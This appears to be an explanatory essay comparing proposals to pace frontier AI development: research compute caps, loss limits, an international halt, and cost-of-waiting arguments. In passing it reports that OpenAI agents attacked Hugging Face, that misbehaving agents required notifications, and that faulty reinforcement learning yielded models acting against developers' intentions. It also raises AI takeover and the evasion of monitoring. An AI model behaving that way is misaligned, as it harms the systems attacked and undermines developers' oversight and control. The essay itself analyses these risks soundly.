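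The argument for racing assumes that China will keep advancing at about the same speed whatever American companies do. If so, each month that American companies hold back shortens their lead by a month. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in August when he warned that even a month's delay could let foreign models get ahead. But if Chinese developers make most of their progress by copying, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and an American slowdown shrinks the lead less than it appears to.

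Going as fast as possible may not be the quickest way to make progress. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company has also had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. Avoiding them could plausibly make up for a slowdown of a few weeks, but it would not make up for one that lasted a year.

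### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

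Their reasoning is close to that of the game theorists. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the industry has no way to slow down, though many of its own staff would like one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that a badly designed one could make things worse. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies worry about the pace. It is weaker evidence of what the companies would accept, because signing it required no sacrifice and bound nobody.

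Amodei went further in September. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which METR's later study of Anthropic supports. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

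Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has accepted without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation, including speed limits that would prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep export controls on chips.

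Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A common limit on progress would tend to preserve that lead, so slowing down for safety would also serve the company's interests. This is a good reason for somebody else to set the limit, though it doesn't show that a limit is a bad idea.

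Voluntary coordination also faces legal obstacles. Amodei says some of the most useful forms would need government support. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article says agreement among all the leading developers is likely to be difficult. In Gan's model of three laboratories, one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that joint restraint would, which suggests why developers would need an agreement.

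### A 15 percent cap on research

Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each leading company use at most 15 percent of its compute for research from January 2027. In their illustrations, a company without a cap uses 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers, while a slower company uses 20 percent and 51 percent.

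Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration driven by AI's own research, by a year. Cutting research from 66 to 15 percent of a company's compute reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.4. If its total compute quadruples every year, its research compute returns to the old level after about 12.8 months, so it stays roughly a year behind where it would otherwise have been.

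Progress falls behind gradually. If the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, a milestone that was 12 months away arrives 7.6 months late and one that was 18 months away arrives 9.3 months late. The delay approaches 12.8 months only for distant milestones. If the pace instead rises in direct proportion to research compute, the milestone that was 12 months away arrives 11 months late. A one-year delay is therefore a reasonable rough figure, but towards the high end for an explosion that would otherwise begin in 2027.

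Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, and they mention MIRI's proposed halt as one possibility. So they disagree with MIRI more about what companies could do by January than about the eventual goal.

The cap requires a way to tell what a company's chips are doing. Each company would log every computing job, classify it as capability work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Classification is the hardest step, because a safety experiment can also make a model more capable. Larsen and Dean count such mixed work as capability work.

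In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of total compute, cheating would weaken the cap without making it useless. A company could secretly use 21 percent of its compute for research and, under the square-root rule, progress about 18 percent faster than it should.

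### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, accepts the safety case for pacing and asks how it would affect American security. He argues that the main American advantage over China is compute, since the United States has about nine times as much. Its research lead is only a few months, and China could erase much of it by stealing models or copying methods. Slowing down would give American laboratories time to improve their security.

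Individual companies have a smaller advantage. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This almost exactly matches the square-root rule. The American laboratory could therefore cut its research compute to a little under 30 percent and still match the Chinese laboratory's pace.

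At that rate, an American company that normally used 66 percent of its compute for research could cut that share to about 19 percent before a Chinese counterpart still using 66 percent became faster. The proposed 15 percent cap is slightly lower and would leave the American company about 11 percent slower than the Chinese one, not counting copying in either direction or the help the American company gets from its better models. The cap would probably use up the American lead slowly, so it is tolerable for a year or two but risky as a permanent rule.

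Parrack also argues that the United States could put far more AI to work than China. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). That calculation assumes a single American research programme. If four American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14. Duplicated research would therefore reduce the American surplus, but the basic argument would still hold.

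He considers three objections:

- China might pool its compute while American companies cannot. This is the most serious of them for research speed. If the largest American developer had a fifth of the country's compute, its advantage over a pooled Chinese programme would be only 1.8 to 1, and its research would be about 1.3 times as fast. It would have much less room to slow down.
- Export controls might fail. Every doubling of China's compute relative to America's would double the amount of research compute that an American company had to keep. A policy of pacing therefore makes export controls more important, as Amodei also recognises.
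- The United States might slow down too much by accident and fall behind. With a speed advantage of 1.9, a company that was three months behind could catch up in a little over three months by moving its chips back to research. That works only if it notices in time and if China's better models have not sped up Chinese research in the meantime.

The amount of room for a slowdown is very uncertain, even among analysts who think there is some. Parrack's figures imply that a Chinese laboratory's own research is about 53 percent as fast as an American one's at equal capability. In Gan's main two-country model, the figure is 13 percent. To match the Chinese laboratory's speed, an American company would have to keep nearly 30 percent of its usual research compute on Parrack's figure, but less than 2 percent on Gan's.

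### The compute-overhang argument

A common objection to slowing down is that it only postpones the danger and makes it arrive more suddenly. Chip factories keep running during a slowdown, so when the restrictions end, companies can use the chips that have accumulated (the "compute overhang") to make several months' progress in a few weeks.

Gan's takeoff model, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, gives a rough estimate of a pause's effect. If developers stop capability research for the first 12 months and then return to their usual research share, they reach TED-AI after 23.2 months, only 5.2 months later than without the pause. The overhang erases more than half of the 12-month delay. It also shortens development from 18 months to about 11, which leaves less time to deal with each new level of capability.

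Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path exactly by giving research a quarter of the usual share of its compute. With compute quadrupling each year, an eighth of its chips can do what half of them could do a year earlier. Each milestone then arrives 12 months late, but development still takes the full 18 months, and the laboratory can use the remaining chips to serve customers or do safety research.

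Gan calculates that a policy of this kind would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent if all the spare compute went to safety research. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. The result assumes that safety research is productive enough for the policy to keep both its promised limit on danger and its 12-month deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity, but the arithmetic about chips doesn't depend on it.

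An overhang is therefore dangerous mainly when a limit ends suddenly. If companies dropped the 15 percent cap after a year, their research compute would rise 4.4-fold overnight, and a milestone originally 18 months away would arrive only about three months late. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They argue that this makes a slowdown harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that governments could lift limits gradually or keep them.

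The argument also assumes that companies keep buying chips, as they did during the lull of summer 2026. They probably would under the 15 percent cap too, because most of the freed compute would serve paying customers. But a long halt that made new data centres unprofitable would leave a smaller overhang and cause a longer delay. No developer has held back for long enough to show how large the eventual jump would be.

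### Limits on training and on pretraining loss

A limit on the size of training runs is easier to define than a limit on research, but better algorithms weaken it every year. In the earlier worked example, freezing training compute lengthens the wait for AGI from 2.8 to 6.3 years. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, the wait under the freeze is only 3.9 years. A cap on final training runs also leaves companies free to use their other chips for experiments that make the permitted runs more effective.

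Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a ceiling at that level would not have stopped them. To hold back progress, regulators would have to lower the ceiling as methods improved, and they would need to know how fast that was happening.

Pachocki suggests that companies agree not to train a model whose pretraining loss is below a common limit until researchers have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. More compute and better pretraining methods both lower the loss, so a company could not get around this limit just by using its chips more efficiently. He also accepts a competitive disadvantage, since publishing OpenAI's pretraining losses shows its rivals where it stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman hopes the field can agree to common limits.

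凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomes the data but sees three problems with a limit based on loss. First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

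OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress that followed, including the first reasoning models. Cotra and Denain found that the loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, so such a limit would matter more now.

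Larsen and colleagues give a simple example of how a company might cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. OpenAI also measured its losses on text from its own code, so rivals would need a shared test set to compare results.

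Under a loss limit, companies could still discover better pretraining methods and save them for later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) raises the same concern. Unused methods are in one respect worse than unused chips, because a rival can steal them. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit algorithmic research as well. They also think an existing pretrained model may already be good enough to become a superhuman AI researcher through reinforcement learning. They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could later extend.

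Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss does not measure these. But capability tests are easier to dispute than a single number, and METR's study of Anthropic showed how hard it is to measure the speed-up. A workable limit would probably combine several measures and rely on auditors who can examine how a company trained its model.

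### An international halt

MIRI doubts that companies can make superintelligence safe in a year or two of slower progress. In November 2025 it published an example agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be built safely. MIRI acknowledges that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but considers racing much more dangerous.

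The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. Governments would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. At realistic efficiency, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a small group could not easily break it in secret.

MIRI also wants to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. It estimates that this requirement falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10^24 operations could match a model trained with 10^26 after 13 to 20 months. A halt to research would slow this decline, but it is harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count large data centres more easily than they can tell whether a few researchers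 are working on a better training method.

Amodei's objection that a halt would let authoritarian states win applies only if democracies halt alone, and MIRI's agreement is meant to include China. The stronger objection is that China or the United States might cheat. In Gan's two-country model, cooperation usually breaks down within about two years, because growing compute shortens the time a secret programme needs to catch up. Both countries in the model can keep adding chips during the pause, so an agreement that also controlled the chip supply could last longer, although it would be harder to negotiate.

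### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), rejects the idea that not building superintelligence is the safe choice. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

In his simplest case, people have 40 more years to live without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. If *p* is the chance that it does, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *p* below about 97 percent.

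The answer changes if people can wait for a safer launch. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die each year. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and safety work lowers it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk, which barely offsets the deaths of people a successful launch would have saved. Bostrom calculates that the best delay in this case is eight months. If safety work halves the risk every year, the first year removes ten points and the best delay is 2.6 years.

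| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's argument provides weaker support for racing than his 97 percent figure suggests. In an AI Futures Project example that Gan uses, the risk is 75 percent and a year's pause reduces it to 40 percent. Under Bostrom's assumptions, those numbers justify waiting between four and five years, far longer than the delay the 15 percent cap would provide. If the risk were 5 percent and safety work lowered it slowly, he would not wait at all. Counting future generations would generally favour waiting longer, because a catastrophe would also prevent their lives.

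Under many sets of assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before fully deploying it. The pause would then come when researchers can study the system they are worried about. But companies would have to stop when competition is strongest and a rival may be only months behind, so the plan depends on the same kind of agreement as the other proposals. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

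### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much future generations count. But the answers to several factual questions would change what many of these people recommend.

One question is how fast Chinese developers could advance without American frontier models to copy. If they could advance almost as fast as American companies, a unilateral American slowdown would soon give them the lead. But American companies could nearly stop for a year and stay ahead if Gan's 13 percent estimate is right. Records of how much compute Chinese developers use and how well they do without distilled data would help answer this question.

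People also disagree about how much a month of delay improves safety. Amodei expects a year or two of work on current models to help a great deal, while MIRI expects the problem to take much longer to solve. If delay does little to reduce the danger, the moderate proposals lose much of their appeal, and the choice is closer to racing or halting indefinitely. Developers could get some evidence by checking whether safety methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next.

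Nearly all the proposals also depend on compute remaining scarce and necessary. Larsen and Dean's auditors would count chip-hours, MIRI's inspectors would look for large clusters, and Parrack relies on a ninefold advantage in chips. If AI researchers learned to make rapid progress with few experiments, secret programmes would be harder to find, and the American lead in chips would offer much less protection.
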